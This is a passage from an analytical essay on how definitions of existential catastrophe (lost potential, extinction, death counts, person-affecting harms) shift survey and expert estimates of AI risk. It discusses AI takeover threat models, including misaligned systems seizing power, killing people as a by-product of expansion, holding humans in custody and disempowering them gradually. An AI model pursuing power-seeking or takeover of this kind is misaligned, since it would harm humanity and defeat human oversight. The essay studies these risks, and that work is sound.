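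This definition covers much more than AI takeover. It includes a future in which humanity survives but makes "suboptimal use of AI" and so falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader on LessWrong noticed that it also seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented had someone built it in time. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. Another reader objected that the question combined the risk of "too much" AI with the risk of "too little". They pointed out that avoiding each would require very different actions, so the combined number gives little guidance about what to do.

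The same respondents estimated how likely each scenario was to be the cause if a catastrophe did happen. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. So even among specialists, takeover made up only about half of the risk they counted as existential catastrophe from AI.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". For a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety, the median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30 percent. For a loss caused by AI systems not doing what "the people deploying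 them wanted/intended", the median was 30 percent and the mean about 40 percent.

Respondents had to decide what "drastically" meant. One, who answered 20 percent to both questions, wrote that the wording could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, or one in which "we destroy the world", and tried to choose an answer between the two readings. Another respondent included the possibility that AI would shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. The people in that future might be perfectly content, but people who had developed along a slightly different path would dislike it.

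In the discussion afterwards, Bensinger said he would count the loss of 10 percent of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that Ord's threshold is much higher. Bensinger replied that the threshold hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with advanced AI would almost always destroy at least 98 percent of the future's value. MacAskill and Assadi question this assumption. Without it, the threshold could change a respondent's answer considerably, as in the earlier example of partly aligned AI.

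### Estimates of extinction or disempowerment

The largest surveys on extinction or disempowerment come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

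| Cause in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the event in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, as also happened in 2022. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean only slightly.

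The researchers also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, or machines that can do every task better than people. They assumed such machines would exist and divided 100 percent probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Because the medians were similar, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something like it.

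In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction rather than disempowerment. It thinks the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about outcomes other than extinction. It also warns that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead people. News headlines did this in early 2024, when they reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

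Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who expect an AI catastrophe. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. This fairly describes the question about long-run effects, but not the three about extinction or disempowerment. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The result for "inability to control" suggests that specifying a mechanism might have raised the estimates. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company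 Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts also defends the sample. Only 15 percent of the researchers it contacted responded, but the invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who started reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5 percent, so worried enthusiasts can't account for that number. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but hadn't published the results when the *FAQ* appeared in October 2025.

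### Estimates of deaths

Forecasters often prefer to count deaths because others can later check whether the forecast was right. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 people or fewer (*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, 2023). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of it causing extinction at 3 percent. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent.

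Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a newer panel about AI and mass death, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). This time, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. Respondents gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI was still only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid. Each figure assumes a particular level of AI progress by 2030, so neither is an overall estimate of AI risk.

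Comfortable custody generally doesn't count as a catastrophe under either definition, however much potential it destroys. The one exception is the earlier example, in which the AI limits births until only 10 million people are left. Decades after the takeover, most of the remaining people would be old, and more than 10 percent of them might die of natural causes within five years. Read literally, the 2026 definition could then count this as a catastrophe, even though nobody had died early.

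Counting deaths misses outcomes in which people suffer under AI control for a long time without dying. A threshold of 10 percent of the population killed also puts an event that kills 800 million people in the same category as one that kills eight billion, although the second is about ten times as bad for the people alive today.

Some other thresholds are far lower. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of the opinions of 272 experts, counts outcomes with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as "catastrophic". A disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, would meet either threshold. Estimates that use these thresholds can't be compared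 directly with Ord's 1 in 10, which is for the loss of humanity's long-term potential.

A count of deaths can also leave out much of the harm from political change. The panel's median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute had to ask about this separately because a country can lose its democracy without many deaths.

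The table below applies the main definitions to comfortable custody in which the AI wastes nearly all of the future's potential.

| Estimate | Event | Median or single estimate | Does comfortable custody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 10 percent | Yes |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Extinction or drastic loss of potential that better decisions about AI could have prevented | 10 percent | Yes |
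| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30 percent | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5 or 10 percent | Only if the respondent thinks it is severe enough |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25 percent | On most readings |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | A population of 5,000 or fewer because of AI | 3 percent (AI experts), 0.38 percent (superforecasters) | No |
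| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Death of more than 10 percent of people within five years because of AI | 2 percent (slow progress), 10 percent (rapid progress) | Generally not |

### Samples, dates and answer scales

All else being equal, a broader definition of catastrophe should produce a probability at least as high as a narrower one, since it includes every outcome the narrower one covers. But the surveys in the table differ in so many other ways that nobody can attribute the gaps between their estimates to the definitions.

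The event in the Summit survey closely resembles the one in the AI Impacts surveys, but the Summit median is 25 percent, compared with 5 and 10 percent in the AI Impacts surveys. The Summit question covered all causes and left out the word "severe", which might explain part of the gap. But the Summit respondents had also chosen to work on existential risk, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

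Answers can differ even more between groups asked almost the same question. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put a version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the median of 5 percent among AI researchers. After the talk and discussion, it was in the 60 to 80 percent range.

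Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers. Respondents also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. But the audience had come to hear about a book with an alarming title, and self-selection probably explains much of why the estimates were high. The event also changed some answers. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the topic before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

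Estimates of the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence also differed widely between samples. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters as roughly "junior AI professionals". Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 percent of researchers gave such outcomes a chance of 10 percent or more.

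Of the two surveys from 2020 and 2021 on lost value, the one with the narrower definition had the higher median. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that didn't do what people intended, and its median was 30 percent. Clarke and colleagues counted misuse of AI, poor use of AI and disasters that AI could have prevented, and their median was 10 percent.

The organisers of both surveys discussed possible reasons for the gap. Among respondents who named an employer, five of Bensinger's 27 worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The MIRI respondents had a median of 70 percent on Bensinger's second question. But the median was still 26 percent after excluding them and everyone who named no employer, so MIRI staff can't account for the whole gap. Bensinger's own connection to MIRI and an online debate that some respondents had been following may also have influenced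 the answers.

The answer scale may be another reason. Bensinger let people write any probability, while the other survey offered a list that began at 0.0001 percent, with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent. Bensinger thought such a list might lead respondents to think low answers were more normal.

The format of a question can have an enormous effect on the estimates of people who don't usually work with small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as odds. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would react so strongly, because someone who believes in a one-in-a-million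 risk would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5 percent. It also notes that researchers have found this effect only once. Even so, no plausible change in the definition of catastrophe could change estimates as much as the format did in this experiment.

### Asking the same people about different events

Comparing several answers from the same people avoids some of these problems. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups discussed their reasons and estimated the probabilities of several kinds of AI disaster.

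Their main definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that the human population stayed below one million, or annual world economic output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. They also asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years. Another set of questions covered a wider group of bad outcomes: extinction, the human population falling by at least half, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

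| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Median of concerned group | Median of sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 20 percent | 0.12 percent | About 170 to 1 |
| Death of more than 60 percent of people within five years | 32 percent | 1 percent | 32 to 1 |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes | 35 percent | 7.6 percent | About 5 to 1 |

The sceptics' median for the wider set of outcomes was more than 60 times their median for extinction or collapse. For the concerned group, the ratio was less than two. Much of the apparent disagreement about "existential catastrophe" was therefore about whether AI would go as far as killing nearly everyone or permanently ending civilisation. The groups still disagreed about timing. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of the wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics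 at 30 percent, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100.

Under these definitions, an AI that keeps 10 million people in comfortable custody and runs a huge economy has caused neither extinction nor collapse, because the population and economic output are both far too high. This would still belong to the wider group of bad outcomes once the population had fallen by half. If the AI kept eight billion contented people instead, the outcome wouldn't belong even to that group. Neither case would be an existential catastrophe in this study, but both might be under Ord's definition.

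The researchers chose their definition partly for practical reasons. They wanted to stay closer to Ord's, but they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether humanity had lost its long-term potential or entered a dystopia it could never leave. Advisers who were worried about AI thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), a summary of the project. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. In a later discussion, he estimated that the project's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would probably grow enormously after a takeover, and that whoever was in power would keep some humans alive.

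In one of Greenblatt's examples, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually own most resources, without killing large numbers of people. He counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity loses long-term potential. But he accepts that others may not find it so bad, since everyone alive could live a full life with reasonable resources. To identify a takeover more directly, he suggests asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Under this test, custody would be a takeover whether or not the people in it were happy.

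The definition also affected how at least one participant's forecast changed. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe during the project. One of them had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. This made them appear less worried about AI, but their estimate might not have changed under Ord's definition.

The project doesn't measure the effect of definitions precisely. Each group had only 11 members, and the researchers chose the groups for their disagreement. Each participant also answered every question, so people could adjust one answer to fit another.

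To isolate the effect, researchers would have to split one sample into random groups and change only the event each group estimates. One group could estimate the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, another the chance that AI takes lasting control by then while most people survive, and a third the chance that AI permanently destroys most of the future's value. The date, answer scale and assumptions about regulation would stay the same. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so it could do this simply by separating extinction from disempowerment.

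Researchers could also ask each person to divide 100 percent among outcomes that don't overlap, including extinction, miserable custody, comfortable custody and continued human control. Readers could then add up the probabilities of the outcomes they regard as catastrophic. A few people, including Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, have published more detailed estimates of their own, but no large survey has used such a list. The format might lower the estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a mean of 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide up 100 percent, but means of 14 to 19 percent when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

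## How would the probabilities change if only harm to particular people counted?

On a person-affecting view, death counts come closer to measuring what matters than estimates of lost potential do, but they still leave out many harms. Without killing anyone, an AI could deny everyone centuries of healthy life that better medicine would have given them. A person-affecting definition of catastrophe has to specify which harms to particular people count and how much harm amounts to a catastrophe.

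### Three definitions

Under the simplest definition, early death, AI causes a catastrophe if most existing people die sooner than they otherwise would have. A broader lost-welfare definition counts any event in which existing people lose most of the welfare they would otherwise have had, whether through death, misery or the loss of their freedom. A bad-lives definition includes all of this and also counts future people, but only those whose lives are so bad that never existing would have been better for them. We can take "most" to mean more than half, which matches Greaves's benchmark with α at 50 percent.

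| Outcome | Early-death | Lost-welfare | Bad-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within a few years | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Comfortable custody, with lives of normal length | No catastrophe | Depends on how long people would otherwise have lived | Depends on how long people would otherwise have lived |
| Custody that makes existing people miserable | No catastrophe | Catastrophe if they lose more than half of their remaining welfare | Catastrophe if they lose more than half of their remaining welfare, or if later lives are worse than not living |
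| Custody that is comfortable at first but terrible for later generations | No catastrophe | Depends on how long existing people would otherwise have lived | Catastrophe |
| People freely stop having children, and humanity dies out peacefully | No catastrophe | Probably no catastrophe | Probably no catastrophe |

The early-death definition gives an absurd result when an AI keeps people alive but miserable. If an AI imprisoned eight billion people and tormented them until they died of old age, nobody would have died early, so the definition would not count what happened to them. Deaths are much easier to forecast than welfare, though, so the definition is still useful for working with published estimates.

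Extinction isn't automatically a catastrophe under any of these definitions. If people simply stopped having children, the last generation would lose most of its welfare only if the loss of purpose Scheffler describes were very large.

The bad-lives definition needs an extra argument, because Narveson's reasoning about happy lives also seems to show that existing can't be worse than never existing. A person-affecting theorist might reply that someone who suffers is there to complain, while nobody is there to complain about a happy life that never began. This common view goes beyond the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

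Anyone who accepts it has to care about the distant future after all. In the earlier example, an AI kept 10 million people in custody for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ years of life. Suppose these lives are only slightly worse than not living, so that a hundred years of them are as bad as one ordinary year is good. The total harm would then equal the loss of 10¹⁴ ordinary years. Killing everyone alive today would take away 320 billion years of life if each person had 40 years left, so the long custody would be about 300 times as bad.

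### How long would people otherwise have lived?

The lost-welfare definition depends on a baseline, meaning the lives that existing people would have had if the AI had not taken over. Suppose that years of life are all equally good. If people would otherwise have lived for B more years and they live for L years in custody, custody costs them this share of what immediate extinction would cost:

(B − L) / B

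If people would live 40 more years whether or not they were in custody, the share is zero, and comfortable custody is no catastrophe. But advanced AI might also transform medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes a life expectancy of about 1,400 years for people whose risk of death stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If people would otherwise have lived that long and the AI gives them only 40 years, they lose 1,360 years each, or 97 percent of what they would lose through extinction. This meets even the stricter of Greaves's thresholds, although the people in custody live just as long and as well in both calculations.

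Nobody knows which baseline is right, so it makes sense to average over them. Let q be the probability that people would get 1,400 years if there were no takeover, and assume they would otherwise get 40. Their expected remaining life is then 40 + 1,360q years, and they would lose 1,360q years in custody with normal lifespans. That loss is more than half of the total if q is above 3 percent, and more than 90 percent if q is above about 26 percent. So someone who cares only about existing people, and gives radical life extension at least a 1 in 20 chance, should count comfortable custody as a catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold.

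This result is less certain than it looks from the arithmetic, because describing custody as "comfortable" doesn't specify how good the medical care is. An AI that could settle other star systems could presumably cure ageing, and it might give people in custody the same medicine they would have developed in freedom. If they lived more than 700 years under its care, they would lose less than half of the 1,400-year baseline.

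Later years might also matter less than earlier ones. If each year counted for 1 percent less than the one before, the next 40 years would contain about a third of the value of a 1,400-year life. The loss from custody with normal lifespans would then be about 67 percent of the loss from extinction, which meets the 50 percent threshold but not the 90 percent one.

If a treatment that would have saved someone's life was about to become available, and another person destroyed it, most people would think the patient had suffered a serious harm. An AI that took over shortly before people developed life-extending medicine, and then withheld it, would be doing much the same thing to everyone. Some people will think the comparison is a mistake, because nobody has been promised 1,400 years. Our great-grandparents died without antibiotics or heart surgery, and we don't usually describe their lives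 as a catastrophe. But nothing took those treatments away from them, whereas the AI would be taking away medicine that people were about to have.

Bostrom noted in 2013 that longer lives would change what the person-affecting view implies. After technological maturity, he argued, people who lived as software, or whose bodies could always be repaired, might have no fixed limit on their lifespans. The amount of life available to them would be "proportional to the amount of physical resources they control". Bostrom concluded that even a person-affecting theorist should judge a technologically mature civilisation by its prospects over the rest of the universe's lifetime rather than by how well things go at the start.

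Taken to its limit, this brings back most of the lost potential that the person-affecting view had left out. If eight billion people shared Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, each would have more than 10²⁴ years. Custody that lasted 1,400 years, or a million, would then deprive people who are already alive of nearly all their potential, so custodial survival would again be almost as bad as extinction.

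Such numbers may not describe a single life, since it's doubtful that a person would still be the same person after a trillion years in any sense that matters to us. They also describe what is physically possible rather than what is likely. Greaves rejected the best possible future as a measure of humanity's potential, and for similar reasons a person's best possible future is a poor measure of what they would otherwise have had. Expected lifespan is a better baseline, but estimates of it will vary enormously. Two people who agreed that only existing people count, and agreed about everything the AI would do, could still disagree about whether comfortable custody was a catastrophe because only one of them expected a cure for ageing.

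### How many people would a takeover kill?

Published estimates rarely say how long people would live under AI control, but a few researchers have guessed how many would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about 50 percent of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

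Most of these deaths would be a by-product of industrial growth. An AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as it expanded, perhaps by boiling the oceans or dismantling the Earth for materials. But Greenblatt thinks that sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. The AI might therefore let people live if it cared about them even slightly, or if another powerful agent, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so.

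Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. He puts the chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough at about 20 percent, for instance because several AI systems were racing to expand and none could risk a delay. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion because of such a motive. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

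An AI might also kill people to win power or hold on to it. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. Altogether, this gives about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, so the expected share killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

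Greenblatt's definition of death is unusually broad. It includes changing people without their informed consent so drastically that they become extremely different, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. He would count everyone in such a world as dead, though an outside observer might see healthy, contented people in comfortable custody. This definition suits a person-affecting view well, because the people who existed before the change have arguably lost everything, even though their bodies survive.

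Scanning people's brains and running them as software is a harder case. Greenblatt counts this as death if the AI does it without consent and the person would object on reflection. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader thought that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans around would be quite likely to upload them, since it could then store them using few resources and trade them later. Many people would regard this as death, or close to it, whatever they might think afterwards. Another reader pointed out that some religious people would prefer ordinary death. Greenblatt replied that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much, because keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources.

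Greenblatt counts extinction if AI causes it within 300 years of the takeover. That window is reasonable for someone who cares about the species, but it's too long for the early-death definition. If an AI sterilised everyone and let them live out normal lives, humanity would be extinct well within 300 years without anyone dying early. Greenblatt has since said that he expects most of the deaths within a few years of the takeover, so the long window probably makes little difference to his estimate of deaths.

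Others disagree strongly about the slight motive. One reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who spends the whole budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might care a little about people and still prefer whatever it could do with the extra resources, since even a billionth of the reachable universe would be enormous. Greenblatt answered that people often show another kind of concern, since even most utilitarians would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, and that an AI might have similar scruples. It is an open question whether training would give it those scruples.

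One reader of the version on Redwood Research's blog put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If Greenblatt is right that an AI without any such motive would kill everyone, this reader should expect extinction in at least 85 percent of takeovers instead of 25 percent. Greenblatt later raised his own estimates of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity, to perhaps 35 percent, and that it would cause something like extinction, to perhaps 25 percent. If that 25 percent replaces his earlier 15 percent for industrial growth alone, and his other guesses stay the same, the total chance of extinction given a takeover rises to about a third.

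He describes his original estimates as "pretty low-effort notes", and says that on typical worldviews it shouldn't matter much whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people. This makes sense if the main loss is the long-term future, which the AI would control in either case. On a person-affecting view, the share of people killed is one of the most important numbers to estimate. Researchers have probably studied it less than that view would warrant because so many of them also worry about the lost future.

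### From takeover to deaths

Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, estimated in 2026 that there was about a 35 percent chance of AI takeover in the next ten years, and he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining their numbers gives a 35 percent chance of takeover, an expected 17.5 percent of people killed, and about a 9 percent chance of extinction.

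The 17.5 percent is the expected share of people killed by takeover, about 1.4 billion people, not the probability of a catastrophe. The average would be the same if there were a 17.5 percent chance that everyone would die, or if it were certain that 17.5 percent of people would die, but the probability that most people die would be 17.5 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

If AI takes over, Greenblatt's figures put the probability that the takeover kills most people between 25 and about 77 percent. The minimum is the 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, an average of 35 percent of people die. If the deaths were spread evenly across those cases, none of them would kill most people, and the probability would stay at 25 percent. But the average would also be 35 percent if 70 percent of those cases each killed just over half of humanity and the rest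 killed nobody, which would raise the probability to about 77 percent. With a 35 percent chance of takeover, the overall probability of a takeover that kills most people is between 9 and 27 percent.

| What we measure, using Shlegeris's chance of takeover and Greenblatt's guesses | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI takeover within ten years | 35 percent |
| Probability that the takeover kills more than half of existing people | 9 to 27 percent |
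| Probability that it leads to human extinction | About 9 percent |
| Expected share of existing people killed | 17.5 percent |
| Expected share of remaining life lost, if people would otherwise live 40 more years | About 17.5 percent |
| Expected share of remaining life lost, if people would otherwise live 1,400 more years | About 34.5 percent |

For the last two rows, we assume that the deaths happen soon after the takeover and that the survivors live comfortably for another 40 years. With the shorter baseline, survivors lose nothing, so the expected loss equals the expected share killed. With the longer one, each survivor loses 97 percent of the life they would otherwise have had. This adds 17 percentage points to the 17.5 percent expected to die, for an expected loss of 34.5 percent.

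Switching to a person-affecting view halves the expected loss if people would otherwise have lived normal lifespans, but hardly changes it if the AI prevents them from living for 1,400 years. The assumption about how long people would otherwise have lived can affect the answer as much as the choice between the impersonal and person-affecting views.

The definitions can also diverge further than these figures show. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes futures in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep to the deals they make, although he also regards a peaceful loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe. Someone who counts lost potential would therefore add the probability of such futures to the 35 percent, while someone who counts early deaths would add little or nothing.

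### What if a takeover would kill nearly everyone?

Changing the definition makes much less difference to the estimates of people who expect a takeover to kill almost everybody. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence drives humanity extinct or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

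Levin thinks people would fight back. If they saw the oceans start to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI would need an oddly precise degree of concern for human life to kill billions of people as a side effect but still choose a non-lethal way of disempowering the rest.

Levin also argues that a society's defences tend to fail all at once. During a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they run out of beds or drugs, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then the enemy can massacre them. He expects something similar with a hostile superintelligence, because a world without working hospitals, power grids or factories would have little protection against engineered diseases or self-building robots.

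His third argument is an analogy with plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35 or 50 percent of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that. He thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. Finally, he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people. Current systems that defy their users often seem to be acting out a confused or malicious persona, and a more powerful system might kill people even when it had nothing to gain.

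These are good reasons to expect fewer cases in the middle, but they don't show how often a takeover would kill almost no one. People can only fight back if they notice what is happening in time. Greenblatt points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI might do better by slowly gaining control than by starting a war that people could win. People may also lose control without any single decisive event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a process in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems, and institutions come to depend on them, until people have no realistic way to take back control. In that case there would be no visible disaster, such as the oceans boiling, to alert people, and there might never be a clear time when it made sense to resist.

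Levin's 89 percent may also depend on what he counts as a takeover. If about half of humanity dies in his middle group, the expected share of people killed across all outcomes is 29 + 4, or about 33 percent. Dividing this by 37 percent, the combined probability of the two deadlier groups, gives 89 percent, so he seems to exclude every outcome in which fewer than 1 percent of people die from his count of takeovers. If 13 of the remaining 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the total chance of takeover would be 50 percent, and the expected share killed in a takeover would fall to about 66 percent.

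The choice of definition has little effect, at least on his own figures. He puts the probability that superintelligence kills more than 1 percent of people at 37 percent, the expected share killed at about 33 percent, and the probability of near-total or total extermination at 29 percent. Shlegeris's corresponding figures range from 35 percent down to 9 percent, so the two differ widely on extinction even though their estimates for takeover are almost identical.

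### Carlsmith's six steps

Earlier estimates show where the definition enters the calculation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65 percent | 65 percent |
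| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
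| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

The definition of existential catastrophe affects only the last step of Carlsmith's estimate, the 95 percent probability that permanent human disempowerment would be such a catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition, but he says he hasn't thought very much about the 95 percent and invites readers to substitute their own definition. A person-affecting theorist can keep the first five steps, which give a 5.4 percent chance of permanent disempowerment, and then ask what disempowerment would do to the people living at the time.

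If we borrow Greenblatt's guesses, the expected share of people killed is 2.7 percent and the probability of extinction is about 1.4 percent. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If the whole increase came from the first five steps, both figures would roughly double. Either way, they are very uncertain, since Carlsmith found that plausible low and high values for his steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

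Replacing the last step also changes which reasons for optimism are relevant. Carlsmith mentions that disempowerment might be less bad if the AI systems were conscious and happy, or if intelligent beings tended to arrive at similar goals. Happy AI minds could make up for humanity's losses only on an impersonal view, because on a person-affecting view the happiness of new beings would not compensate the people who were harmed. But if the AI shared enough of our values to treat people well, that would be a reason for optimism on both views.

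The fifth step can also cover very different situations. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms could fall well short of existential catastrophe. A well-known mathematical result about AI power-seeking defines power in yet another way, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI could seek that kind of power out of a selfless desire to help people. Carlsmith means something stronger, that nearly everyone loses control involuntarily and permanently, but even then people could live well or badly afterwards.

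The timing of a takeover before 2070 matters much more to a person-affecting estimate than to an impersonal one, because fewer of today's people would be alive to suffer from a later takeover. If everyone now alive had exactly 40 more years, an extinction 30 years from now would take ten years of life from each of them, a quarter of what it would take today. On the total view, a 30-year delay barely changes how much of the future is lost. Strictly, a person-affecting estimate therefore needs a probability for each decade as well as a total, unless it also counts people who will be born before the takeover whatever anyone does, as many person-affecting theorists would.

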